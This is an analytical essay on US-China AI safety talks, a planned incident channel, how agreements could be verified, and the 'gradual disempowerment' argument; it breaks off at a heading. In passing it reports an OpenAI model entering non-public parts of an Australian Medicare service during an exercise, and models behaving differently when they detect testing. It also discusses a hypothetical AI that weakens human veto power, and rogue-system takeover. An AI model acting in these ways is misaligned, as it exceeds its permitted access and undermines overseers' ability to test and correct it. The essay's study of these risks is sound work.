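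Some of Trump's officials were working against closer ties. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) describes sanctions on Chinese firms in the weeks before the visit and a memo in which Kratsios accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to copy American AI. The usual method is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

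The leaders still agreed to begin a new round of talks on AI safety. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, Chow (2026) quoted former American officials who thought the talks would give Washington useful insight into China's progress and vulnerabilities. An essay from Fudan University in Shanghai (2026) called the long-term prospects for cooperation "promising".

Xi made his return visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, less than two weeks after the American AI companies called for a slower pace. Sam Altman suggested that Trump and Xi could win the Nobel Peace Prize for a deal on AI safety. Neither government was encouraging. Trump wrote on 14 September that the only guardrail America needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and added, "Whoever wins AI, wins!" The same day, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman called the American debate "fear-mongering",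 as Forlini (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*.

Experts who spoke to Forlini that week expected little. The table compares their predictions with what happened. Paul Triolo works for DGA, an advisory firm, and George Chen works for The Asia Group, a consultancy.

| Expectation before the summit | Position in early December |
|---|---|
| Triolo: the leaders would begin discussing AI safety, but any agreement was "a long way" off | Right about a slowdown, though they did agree on a dialogue and an incident channel |
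| Triolo: the countries had no shared view of which models to test, or how | No common tests announced; the United States wants to discuss testing |
| Chen: an agreement not to weaponise AI was on the table | No such agreement; an understanding in November on human involvement in military decisions |
| Chen: the leaders might explore principles against misuse by non-state groups | Not mentioned in the September announcements of the dialogue and the channel |

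The experts were right about the main question but slightly too pessimistic about smaller steps. The Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026), published ten days before the leaders met, was well judged, since its full title adds, "Don't count them out either."

After the visit, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to "exchange views on risks and benefits", using the administration's term for AI. China called it an "AI Dialogue". Both governments promised another exchange in or by November and a channel for reporting incidents, according to the announcements quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, found no major breakthroughs but cited analysts who valued the working groups as a possible way to stop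 problems from escalating.

By 2 October Trump was dismissive again, rejecting calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that when he met Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control.

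The Shenzhen meeting produced an understanding about military AI. Bessent said the leaders agreed that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". This understanding is broader than the 2024 statement by Xi and President Biden, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Bessent did not describe how compliance would be checked, but he said the two countries' competition over AI would not affect the understanding.

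### What the incident channel covers

Bessent said the channel should let either government quickly notify the other of a serious incident involving its models. He also wanted the dialogue to cover checks on advanced models before release and human authority over important decisions, but China's public summary did not list those subjects, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

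By mid-November, neither government had publicly explained who would staff the channel, what would count as an incident or what should happen after a warning. As announced, the arrangement includes no inspections and no requirement to stop training a model that has caused an accident.

The missing definition matters because ambiguous cases have already occurred. In June 2026, during a training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records. If an American model did the same to a Chinese government service, US officials would have to decide whether the incident was serious enough to report. Chinese officials might notice it first and take it for espionage.

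Christopher LaRoche wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. A warning about such a failure would help only if the other government believed it. Because a government caught spying could falsely blame a runaway model, the warning would have to include some technical evidence. Kyle Chan of Brookings thought cooperation could begin with limited exchanges of nonsensitive technical information.

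The two countries' older crisis lines have also failed simply because one side would not take the call. China's defence minister declined to speak to his American counterpart after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023.

Progress since September has been slow. On 10 November, Bessent still described the channel as something the two countries planned to establish, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). A week later, the governments had not announced a date for the dialogue due that month.

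The talks are also closely tied to trade. Officials discussed early warnings of AI threats at economic meetings in New York before the September summit, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. The trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). If the truce collapses, the AI talks could easily collapse too.

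The channel could still make a slowdown slightly more likely. Governments that think a catastrophe is unlikely have little reason to slow down, and regular reports of accidents from both countries might change their minds. But a government that expects to suffer for reporting honestly will report as little as possible.

### How much time does a lead buy?

Amodei argues that without a deal, democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China. David Sacks put that lead at six to nine months in June 2026, and the research group Epoch AI estimated at the start of the year that it had averaged about seven months since 2023.

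If American developers had a six-month lead over Chinese developers and all cut their pace by half, the lead would be gone after a year. The Americans would have made six months' worth of progress and the Chinese twelve. American AI would also be six months behind where it would otherwise have been. This assumes that Chinese developers keep going at the old American pace, that neither side learns from the other and that a single scale can measure progress.

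In general, let L be the lead in months, r the American pace and c the Chinese pace, with both paces measured as a share of full American speed. The formulas apply when c is greater than r:

months until the lead is gone = L / (c − r)

months of delay to American AI = (1 − r) × L / (c − r)

When c is 1, the total delay always equals the lead, L. A complete stop would use up the lead in six months and slowing by a quarter would use it up in two years, but either would delay American AI by six months in total. A government that insisted on keeping half its lead could delay AI by only three months.

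Chip controls and copying change the result, as the table shows for an American pace cut by half.

| What happens | Lead | Chinese pace | Months until the lead is gone | Delay to American AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The basic case | 6 months | 1 | 12 | 6 months |
| Tighter chip controls slow China by a quarter | 6 months | 0.75 | 24 | 12 months |
| Looser controls or more copying speed China up by a quarter | 6 months | 1.25 | 8 | 4 months |
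| Half of China's progress depends on copying new American models | 6 months | 0.75 | 24 | 12 months |
| China steals a new model's weights, leaving a lead of one month | 1 month | 1 | 2 | 1 month |

Copying helps Chinese companies catch up, but if they depend on new American models, they also slow down when the Americans do. The 24 months in that row is probably an overestimate, because a follower that has nearly caught up has less left to copy and more reason to do its own research. The last row is a good reason to protect model weights before trying to slow down.

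Amodei hoped for an extra year or two of safety research. Only two of these cases give even one year, and in both, China slows by a quarter. The basic case gives nine months if the lead is nine months.

The arithmetic also weights every month of progress equally, which is less realistic if AI is speeding up AI research. At the rate METR measured, models with a six-month lead can complete tasks roughly three times as long. Leaders who expect that gap to decide a war will want to keep it. If China slowed by the same proportion, the lead would not shrink, and the slowdown could continue for as long as both countries complied.

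### What inspectors would have to check

| What inspectors need to know | How they could find out | What is possible now |
|---|---|---|
| How many advanced chips each country has | Factory and sales records, serial numbers, counts in data centres | Fairly good counts of legal exports; much worse ones of smuggled or Chinese-made chips |
| Where the large data centres are | Satellite images, electricity use, chips that report their location | Governments can find the largest sites without permission |
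| What the chips are doing | Inspectors on site, computer logs, repeating samples of the work to check the logs | Simple checks with the owner's help; methods that also protect secrets need more development |
| Whether researchers have found better algorithms | Interviews, whistleblowers, spying | Always incomplete |

Large clusters are hard to hide because they use so much power. A cluster at Biden's old reporting threshold would have 50,000 to 100,000 H100 chips, and at 700 watts each, the chips alone would use 35 to 70 megawatts.

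A violator willing to wait a year could perform 10^26 operations with only about 8,000 H100s running at 40% of their top speed. The chips would draw less than 6 megawatts, which many ordinary data centres use. Most of the 2026 Claude models needed fewer than 10^26 operations. Inspectors would therefore have to count chips in smaller sites too, and start before the stock of undeclared chips grew too large.

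Checks on what chips are doing are the hardest to agree on. Chatham House, a British foreign affairs institute, argues that China cannot accept outside access to confidential model weights and training processes. American companies would be unlikely to welcome Chinese inspectors either. An agreement could begin with less intrusive checks, such as declaring large data centres and letting inspectors count the chips in them, though these would not reveal whether a company was breaking a limit on capability.

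The United States and China could verify a cap on the size of large computing clusters much sooner than a limit on the pace of AI development. Companies could still improve their algorithms under a cap, and each government would suspect the other country's companies of improving theirs faster.

### How far the nuclear comparison goes

Amodei has compared the competition with the nuclear arms race between America and the Soviet Union. That history shows bitter rivals can agree on limits when each fears disaster. After the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the two countries set up the Moscow–Washington hotline in 1963 and reached their first agreement limiting missiles in 1972. Soviet leaders resisted inspections on their territory for decades before accepting them in a 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles.

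AI and nuclear weapons share some of the physical basis for verification. Nuclear weapons need enriched uranium or plutonium, which are difficult to make in secret. Frontier AI needs advanced chips, and only a few factories can produce the best ones.

Nuclear arms control is mostly a poor comparison for an AI agreement. An inspector can count missiles without learning how to build one, but someone who watches a training run closely may learn the methods that make it work. A model's weights are also easier to transfer than a warhead, because anyone with access can copy the file. And private companies build frontier AI for ordinary customers, so limiting it has a direct commercial cost that limits on missiles never had.

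The timing is also much worse for an AI agreement. The talks that led to the 1972 agreement took two and a half years. If the current trend measured by METR lasted that long, the tasks AI can complete would become more than 300 times longer. Negotiators could not set a capability threshold at the start and expect it to be relevant at the end. They would need a rule they could update, and both governments would have to keep trusting whoever updated it.

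### Is an agreement out of reach?

Chatham House thinks cooperation on AI is "near impossible" under present conditions. It argues that the United States has no reason to restrict its industry by treaty when it could regulate at home, and currently prefers not to regulate at all. It thinks lasting rules may come only after a crisis makes doing nothing clearly worse than coordinating.

Chinese suspicion also makes an agreement harder. Boris Babic, a professor at the University of Hong Kong, told Forlini that Amodei's essay was a self-serving attempt to hold on to "a vanishing market lead". Amodei wants to keep advanced chips from China while asking it to accept a speed limit, so the offer looks one-sided from Beijing. Chen said that China did not need American permission to speed up or slow down.

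There is a strong case that the two countries will not agree to a comprehensive treaty in the next year or two, but the argument about American incentives is too simple. If American leaders came to fear a runaway AI wherever it was built, a treaty would give them a way to slow Chinese companies, which domestic rules cannot do.

People who think a deal is possible mainly place their hope in the fear that both governments share. Both have reason to worry about a swarm of AI agents attacking banks or hospitals, or about a terrorist using AI to make a weapon. A model that escaped its developer's control might not stay in the country where it was built. China may also not be racing to the same goal as American companies, which should make restraint easier for it. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* that the two governments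 should start talking before an emergency.

Fear of accidents has so far led to warnings and promises of talks, which require little sacrifice. It would lead to a slowdown only if both leaders blamed accidents on the pace of development and feared another accident more than losing their position. A bad accident could also speed up development, because Beijing might put more money into its own AI if it thought an American AI agent had attacked China deliberately.

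A slowdown agreement seems unlikely before a serious accident and far from certain after one. Governments could still prepare by agreeing on what counts as an incident, testing ways to count chips and deciding which data centres each side would declare. A crisis would leave little time to work these out. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. They could name the officials who will answer the incident channel without conceding anything.

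## What is the argument that competition itself, and not one rogue system, is the danger?

Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and four co-authors made the fullest version of the selection argument in *Gradual Disempowerment*, a paper published in January 2025. They argued that competition would lead AI to gradually replace people in the economy, culture and the state, and that each loss would make the others worse.

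The paper makes a good case that most people could lose influence even if every AI system did what its owner wanted. Its case that everyone, including owners and presidents, would lose influence permanently is much weaker.

### Why institutions have served people

Kulveit and colleagues start from the observation that economies, governments and cultures today broadly give people what they want, though nothing guarantees this. People influence these institutions deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, but also simply by being needed. A company needs staff and a state needs taxpayers and soldiers, so neither can treat people too badly without becoming poorer or weaker. The paper suggests that this dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

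David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who co-wrote the paper, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that "life can only get so bad when you're needed". He thinks Western states have treated their citizens well for two or three centuries because freedom and private property were the best way to achieve growth.

A government's dependence on its people is better understood as setting a minimum for how it treats them than as guaranteeing them freedom. North Korea needs its workers, yet they have almost no say in their government. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a review of the paper, Zvi Mowshowitz points out that even dictators have to keep people alive and able to produce and fight.

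That minimum could disappear if AI did the work better and more cheaply, including managing and making decisions. Economists often reply that people would still find jobs, because trade is still worthwhile with someone who is worse at everything, as long as they are less bad at some things. Duvenaud accepts this in principle but thinks involving people could cost more than they add. Firms don't want to hire 12-year-olds, he says, even for a dollar an hour. Once machines were clearly better at surgery, letting a human surgeon operate would seem as reckless as letting a child do it. Investors would also have less reason to pay for universities and training, so people would fall further behind.

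### How the losses reinforce each other

| Where AI replaces people | What people lose | How this weakens them elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | Wages, and the power to withhold work | Companies that profit from AI can spend more on influencing laws and public opinion |
| Culture | Much of their say over which ideas and customs spread | Handing power to AI comes to seem normal, or even right |
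| State | The government's need for taxpayers, officials and soldiers | The government has less reason to protect people's incomes or let them organise |

Culture is the hardest of these to picture. Groups with bad enough customs used to die out or adopt better ones. Duvenaud's example is the Cathars, a medieval Christian sect that he says rejected violence and sex. If AI does the work, a society could adopt an ideology that is terrible for people and remain just as rich. AI systems will also produce more of what people read and watch, and spend more of the day talking to them.

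*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with Claude, describes how this could begin at work. People who rely on AI might produce work that no longer reflects human values, yet still outcompete people who work without it. The study, which shares two authors with the 2025 paper, found patterns of AI undermining users' autonomy, according to Collins's *A gradual disempowerment reading list* (2026). But someone who relies too much on a chatbot can stop, so these patterns are weak evidence that a whole society could become unable to change course.

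The state matters most because it could protect people from the other losses. A government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, but people would then depend on a government that no longer needed them. Duvenaud expects many people to become full-time activists, campaigning for larger payments to their own group. Governments that gave citizens a real say would be less stable than those that did not, and so at a disadvantage.

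These connections could also work in people's favour. Citizens who own a lot can vote for laws that protect what they own, and a culture that values human choice can keep those laws popular. But Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to make the connections work against people, because decision-makers who resist the pressure to replace people "will eventually be displaced by those who do not".

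### Why aligning each system is not enough

Aligning each AI system with its developer or user would prevent a rogue system, but companies, ministries and armies will use many of the most powerful systems. A system aligned with a company will help the company grow, even if that growth no longer benefits people.

Duvenaud uses clickbait as an example. Viewers regret the time they spend on it, and its producers know they are making clickbait, but longer educational videos get fewer views. If every producer had a perfectly aligned AI assistant, the market would still reward clickbait, and the assistants would help make more of it. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions is not enough, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop the wider process.

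*The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that people could lose control even without competition. It describes a single AI system that tries to promote human welfare but treats people's ability to overrule it as a drawback. If losing that ability lowers its measure of welfare only slightly, the system does better by weakening it. Limiting competition would not fix this, though a developer could try to give human control more weight in the system's goal.

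### Selection without anyone choosing it

An invented market shows how competition can shift power to AI without anyone intending it. Cautious firms, which keep people in charge of most decisions, hold 90% of the market and grow by 20% a year. Firms that hand more to AI hold 10% and grow by 50%. Each year the ratio of the AI-led firms to the cautious ones rises by a quarter, because 1.5 / 1.2 = 1.25. After t years the ratio is:

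AI-led firms / cautious firms = (10 / 90) × 1.25^t

The table starts with a total market size of 100.

| Year | Size of cautious firms | Size of AI-led firms | AI-led firms' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 10 | 10% |
| 5 | 224 | 76 | 25% |
| 10 | 557 | 577 | 51% |
| 15 | 1,387 | 4,379 | 76% |
| 20 | 3,450 | 33,253 | 91% |

After ten years the cautious firms are six times their original size, and their managers may think their policy has worked very well, but firms that hand more to AI now hold most of the market. This shift happens without any firm changing its policy, whereas in the two-player race games each side decides whether to race. Real firms would also copy successful rivals, which would speed up the shift.

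Suppose a common rule makes every firm keep the same level of human control, so that they all grow by 20% and their shares stop changing. If the rule starts in year 0, the AI-led firms stay at 10%, but if it starts in year 10, they stay at 51%. The timing matters a great deal because the rule cannot restore the old balance.

A tax could have the same effect on market shares. If the government took a fifth of the AI-led firms' size at the end of each year, their annual growth would fall from 50% to 20%, because 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2. Kulveit and colleagues suggest a progressive tax on revenue from AI, along with human oversight of important decisions. If a weaker measure let the AI-led firms grow by 26% a year, they would reach half the market in about 45 years instead of about ten.

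If every firm grew at 20% under the rule, the whole market would be about 45% smaller after ten years than without it. A country that imposed the rule alone would give up that growth, and the same arithmetic would then apply between countries as between firms.

Mowshowitz therefore thinks that limiting the use of AI would be much harder than pausing its development. Only a few companies build frontier models, but almost every firm, government department and person could gain an advantage by using them. A coordinated slowdown would give people more time to make rules, but it would not by itself stop firms from handing more decisions to the models they already have.

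### Where the idea came from

The argument is older than the 2025 paper. In *What Failure Looks Like* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described humanity going "out with a whimper" as human reasoning could no longer compete with AI. He also warned that training could favour systems that seek influence while every measured result looked good.

Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell's 2023 classification of AI risks contributed the idea of diffused responsibility, in which many automated systems together cause a harm that is no one's fault in particular. That year, Dan Hendrycks made the evolutionary reasoning explicit in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, arguing that if AI systems differ, and companies and armies keep copying the most competitive ones, selfish traits could spread without anyone wanting them. Kulveit and colleagues connected these ideas to an explanation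 of why institutions had served people in the first place.

### Would owners and voters keep control?

Many readers of the paper object that people will own the AI. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson (2025) accepts that people may stop earning wages, but argues that if AI systems earn no wages either, all income will go to the owners of capital, who are human. Even if AI systems earned wages, competition from new copies could push their pay down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax whatever was left. He expects extreme inequality, but not the disempowerment of everyone.

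The economist Tyler Cowen also assumed that people would own and therefore control AI. Mowshowitz replied that the paper needs an unstated premise, that AI systems will slip out of their owners' actual control. He argues that owners will supervise AI less and less because those who insist on supervising it will lose to those who do not.

That reply conflates delegating decisions with giving up ownership. An owner can leave all the daily decisions to AI and still collect the profits, replace the system or sell the company. Competition gives owners a strong reason to delegate decisions, but it is much less clear why it would make them give up the profits or the right to intervene.

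The invented market has the same weakness, because its cautious firms grow slowly mainly because they use less AI. Suppose instead that they use as much AI as their rivals and differ only in keeping the owner's right to overrule it, and that this lowers their annual growth from 50% to 48%. The AI-led firms would then need about 164 years to go from 10% to half the market. If keeping control slowed the cautious firms' growth for only one year, their rivals' share would rise to about 12% and stay there. The argument holds only if human control puts firms at a large and lasting disadvantage, and its supporters have not shown that it does.

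Duvenaud answers with two examples from English history, which show that legal ownership and formal authority can become worth much less. Before the Industrial Revolution, aristocrats owned the land and had the political connections, but they mostly missed out on the enormous new wealth. Kings once held nearly all the power and ended up as figureheads. But the aristocrats lost ground to other people, and the kings did not lose power quietly, since their decline involved a civil war, an execution and a deposition.

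He also pointed out that ordinary people had no direct way to invest in Anthropic or xAI while those companies were private and growing fast. Anthropic's shares have since begun trading, which partly addresses his complaint, though its early investors had already made most of the gains. The example mainly supports Davidson's prediction that wealth will concentrate among a few people.

Ownership could still be less secure than it looks. Someone who loses their savings today can usually go back to work, but someone who lives entirely on capital cannot, and depends on the state to protect it. Duvenaud thinks life might be very comfortable for a long time, until the machine economy grows so large that land or energy becomes scarce. A family on an acre of land might then seem "criminally decadent" if the same resources could support millions of digital minds. Property taxes already create a similar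 pressure, pushing older people out of large houses.

Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him, suggested that people could negotiate a permanent share of the Earth, since it would be negligible next to the resources in space. Duvenaud asked who could make and keep such a promise. He compared people to monkeys in a forest beside a growing city. A single government might protect the forest, but without one, each neighbour has a reason to take a little more land. He conceded that he had no "slam-dunk story" for why people could not keep a small income forever.

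People without capital would have to rely on voting, which protects them less than ownership would, because a government that does not need its citizens has less reason to respect their votes. Davidson accepts that most people could lose influence this way, but he does not see how the people at the top would lose theirs. A few countries and companies lead in AI, and he thinks the dozens of people who control them would have the motive and the means to stay in charge. He guesses that a future in which alignment is solved but everyone still loses power is about ten times less likely than either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

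That ratio is a rough personal judgement, but the distinction behind it matters. If a few hundred people kept control of AI and everyone else lost their influence, the selection argument would be wrong about humanity as a whole but right about nearly everyone, so most people would have little reason to feel reassured.

### Could aligned AI warn people in time?

If AI is truthful and serves its users, it should be able to tell them that they are losing control. Davidson thinks this would protect leaders in particular, because only a few of them would have to agree on a response, and they would deal with one another repeatedly and could punish anyone who broke a deal. People could also learn more as the problem developed and respond better than now. Duvenaud calls good AI advice the biggest reason for hope.

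He gives two reasons it might not be enough. People can see a disaster coming and still fail to coordinate, as many did before the First World War. On a smaller scale, everyone in a growing company can watch it become more bureaucratic without being able to stop it. Governments may also deny citizens AI that would help them organise an effective protest, while keeping fully loyal systems for themselves.

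The second reason is convincing about the danger to ordinary citizens, but it changes the argument. Those citizens would lack fully aligned AI because other people had deliberately withheld it, which is closer to an ordinary abuse of power than to selection that nobody intends.

Davidson also tried to build the strongest version of the argument he was criticising. He imagined about 20 frontier companies in several rival blocs, with hundreds of other firms adapting the frontier companies' models. In this scenario, customers prefer AI that flatters them and plays down distant dangers, so companies gradually stop offering AI that is truthful about awkward subjects. People adopt beliefs that justify handing over more to AI, such as the idea that AI systems deserve to inherit the future. Anyone who objects seems to be attacking everybody else's way of life.

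Davidson found this more convincing than he had expected but still thought it unlikely. Customers will want accurate AI wherever they can check its answers, and that accuracy might carry over to questions they cannot check. Companies would also have good reason to keep truthful systems for their own use. Duvenaud says it is "not at all clear" whether better coordination or stronger competition will win in the long run, and the paper's conclusion depends on competition winning.

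Davidson also questions whether handing decisions to AI is bad, because people are often selfish and incompetent, and a well-aligned system might serve their interests much better than they could. This is a fair objection to treating every transfer of decisions as a loss, but it is less persuasive if people cannot take the decisions back when the system turns out to be wrong.

### Would people resist?

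Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, makes the most detailed criticism of the mechanism in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026). He argues that Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes things worse. People in their scenario hardly organise, strike or rebel. He thinks this leaves out much of what normally happens when a technology threatens people's livelihoods.

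Jedlička points to the Luddites, who broke textile machinery in 1811 and 1812, and to the Swing Riots of the 1830s, when protesters destroyed threshing machines. Resistance to AI has already included hunger strikes, attempts to corrupt training data and the 2023 Hollywood writers' strike. The workers AI threatens are often highly skilled and may organise better than earlier protesters did. He also suggests that expecting powerful AI may lead people to act before it arrives, so predictions of disempowerment could help prevent it.

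The critique identifies a real gap. In the invented market, for example, nobody boycotts the AI-led firms or votes to tax them, although either could reverse the trend. But the historical examples don't show that resistance would succeed. Jedlička himself says the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, and that unrest can strengthen the existing order if the authorities suppress it.

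Strikes also work because employers need the strikers, and according to the paper, people would lose that leverage. On its assumptions, AI would also strengthen the security forces enough to contain a revolt. Resistance therefore seems much more likely to work while people are still hard to replace, so the speed of replacement is very important. The paper doesn't establish how fast it would be.

Jedlička's other main objection is that countries will take different paths. The European Union may protect workers better than the United States, and the Chinese Communist Party can control how companies use AI. These differences make a uniform worldwide decline less likely, but they also allow competition to favor some countries' approaches over others. If countries that protect people grow more slowly or have weaker armies, they may come under pressure to copy the others. They can keep their protections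 if these do little harm to growth or military strength.

### Why would the loss be permanent?

Even a large loss of influence might be temporary. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats influence as people's practical ability to shape important goals, challenge decisions and change the arrangements that govern AI. It counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have little influence and no realistic way to restore it. Kulveit and colleagues give much more convincing detail on how people could lose influence than on why they could never recover it.

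*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) tries to supply the missing steps in this argument. Institutions begin to see human deliberation as slow and expensive, so they delegate more to AI. People lose the skills they no longer use and eventually can no longer challenge the system, which makes their loss irreversible.

The early steps are plausible, but the last ones are much harder to accept without evidence. People can relearn skills, especially with good AI teachers, and they may not need to understand every decision to replace a system that serves them badly. The loss would be permanent only if something prevented both.

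Duvenaud thinks the most likely course is gradual disempowerment, during which AI takes over much of the military, followed by a coup or some other sudden loss of control. At present, someone who declares himself president still has to persuade soldiers to obey him. A few administrators who controlled an army of robots might not have to persuade anyone. Competition would have weakened everyone else's ability to resist, but it would take a deliberate act, by a person or a rogue system, to make that loss permanent.

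## Does a lasting AI race strengthen the case for worrying about competition itself?

Some people who followed the policy changes of 2025 drew a conclusion that reached well beyond Washington. They reasoned that if nothing could stop the AI race, competition would go on moving control from people to AI, even if every system obeyed its owner. Their reasoning has three steps:

1. The policies of 2025 showed that no agreement can stop the race.
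2. As long as the race lasts, competition rewards whoever hands more to AI.
3. Competition itself is therefore the main danger, more than any rogue system.

The opening claim goes further than the evidence by describing an entrenched race, one that no participant can leave without heavy loss and no available agreement can stop. The claim about competition is mostly right, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because a lasting race also makes a rogue system more likely.

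### Did 2025 show that agreement is impossible?

The policies showed that one government did not want an agreement, not that one was impossible. Neither the revocation nor the refusal to sign in Paris removed any limit on building AI. By late 2026, the same administration had agreed with China to set up a channel for reporting AI accidents.

Even people dismayed by the Paris summit did not call the race unstoppable. In *The Paris AI Anti-Safety Summit*, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that hopes for international coordination were "utterly collapsing" and that some racing now looked inevitable. But he did not rule out future cooperation, and he expected that crises might change the politics "potentially in quite a hurry". He also objected to describing the companies' situation as a prisoner's dilemma, and called it a stag hunt, or assurance game, instead. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*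 argued that a race to the bottom could still be avoided through narrower talks about security risks and through mediation by other countries between the major powers.

The better evidence for an entrenched race predates the policy change. Chatham House points out that Biden's order put few binding limits on developers, and that France and Germany had lobbied to weaken the EU AI Act's rules for large general-purpose models because they worried about competitiveness. Poorer countries mostly want access to AI, so they have little interest in strict rules. Regulators also have far less money than the labs. Britain's £100 million over two years for its AI Safety Institute was, by Chatham House's estimate, less than the major private labs spend in a week. A new American president would not remove any of these obstacles, so the race may last longer than people who blame it on Trump expect.

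Believing that a race is unstoppable can also help make it so. Jedlička uses the example of a bank run, in which customers who wrongly expect a bank to fail all withdraw their money and so cause the failure. If officials and researchers decide that an agreement is impossible, fewer of them will work out how to count chips or define an incident, and an agreement will be harder to reach when somebody wants one. National feeling may also be hard to reverse. In a comment on one of Mowshowitz's essays, a reader of the forum LessWrong warned that a patriotic struggle with China would be "way easier to summon than to control".

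The selection argument doesn't depend on a permanent race, though. A delay of a decade or so in reaching an agreement could matter nearly as much as never reaching one. In the hypothetical market of cautious and AI-led firms, the AI-led share starts at 10% and stays fixed once a common rule on human control takes effect. If the rule comes after one four-year presidential term, the share has reached 21%. If it comes after three terms, the share has reached 62%.

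### Building AI and using it

The selection argument is mainly about using AI, while the race that governments talk about is mostly to build it. The two are connected because each stronger model can do more kinds of work at lower cost, which widens the advantage of firms that rely on AI over firms that keep people in charge. The Action Plan also directly promoted the use of AI.

The race to develop AI and the competitive pressure to use it could each continue without the other. If every developer stopped training new models tomorrow, firms would still spend years finding more work for the existing ones. And a country could let its developers race while requiring people to make the final decisions in its courts and hospitals, which face little foreign competition. The two are most closely connected for exporters and armies, because a country that limits AI use puts its own at a disadvantage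 against foreign rivals.

Mowshowitz found problems with all the rules that Kulveit and colleagues suggested in *Gradual Disempowerment*. An AI that may not own property could pay a person to act as its front. A company could disguise its income from AI as the earnings of its nominal employees. A human overseer who knows that the AI decides better but slows everything down by arguing with it would probably lose the job.

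These are good reasons to expect evasion, but tax and labour laws change how most firms behave even though people evade them. Jedlička borrows an image from Roland's book *War and Technology*, in which an invention opens a door but people decide whether to go through it. Competition puts those who stay behind at a disadvantage, which is the point of the selection argument. The size of that disadvantage depends partly on rules that governments can still write without a treaty.

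A lasting race does strengthen the selection argument, mainly by producing more capable AI sooner. The effect is smaller than the three-step version implies, because much of the competition that matters is between firms under the same government.

### A race also makes a rogue system more likely

Developers in a hurry have less time to find out whether a system is safe. Armstrong and colleagues showed this in their model of competing teams, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, by Matthew Rendall and two co-authors, describes several ways racing could undermine safety. It could take people and money away from safety research, make it harder for American and Chinese researchers to cooperate on safety, and encourage secrecy, which would keep the public from learning about the dangers and debating them.

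Rendall and his co-authors also describe the "unilateralist's curse", which means that if several developers can each act alone, the least cautious of them decides what happens to everyone. They cite a 2020 survey that found 72 projects aiming at AGI in 37 countries, with several of the projects run by people who dismissed safety concerns.

Good testing also takes more care as models improve. Frontier models can often detect when they are being tested, and they sometimes behave differently when they do. A rushed test could easily miss the fault it was meant to find.

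Most of this is argument, and the direct evidence of haste is mixed. The eight states suing OpenAI have not yet proved that it rushed its safety testing, and the company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after poor test results.

Mowshowitz divides the problem into two phases. In Phase 1, people have to align AI and prevent catastrophic misuse. If they manage that, they reach Phase 2, in which they have to keep control of the future while AI outcompetes them at almost everything. His division makes it easier to see what a race does to each danger. Let R be the chance that a rogue system ends human control in Phase 1. Let S be the chance that competition ends it in Phase 2, if people get that far. Leaving misuse aside:

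chance of losing control to a rogue system = R

chance of losing control through competition = (1 − R) × S

The numbers in this table are invented.

| Situation | R | S | Control lost to a rogue system | Control lost through competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreements restrain competition | 10% | 20% | 10% | 18% |
| A race that mainly damages safety work | 40% | 50% | 40% | 30% |
| A race that mainly speeds up the replacement of people | 15% | 50% | 15% | 42.5% |

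When the race mainly damages safety work, the chance of losing control through competition rises from 18% to 30%, but competition is no longer the larger danger because the chance that a rogue system takes control first is 40%. Competition remains the larger danger only if the race speeds up the replacement of people much more than it damages safety work. The policies of 2025 provide no evidence of that. If anything, their most direct effect on safety was to weaken the government's ability to find out what developers were doing.

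The two dangers overlap, although the formula treats them as separate. In the LessWrong discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, a co-author wrote that gradual disempowerment interested them partly because it "increases takeover risk", much as a race does. If AI already runs most companies and much of the army, a rogue system has less left to seize. Davidson, who doubts the paper's conclusion, still valued it for showing how competition contributes to misalignment and to the concentration of power.

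Readers in the same discussion disagreed widely about which danger was larger, for reasons other than the race. One put gradual disempowerment or an extreme concentration of power at about 40%, against perhaps 10% for a direct takeover by a scheming AI after precautions. Another doubted that people would gradually lose control if developers could align each AI with its user with little extra effort. A race bears on that condition, because a developer afraid of falling behind will not put much extra effort into alignment.

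### Did the policy turn produce the interest?

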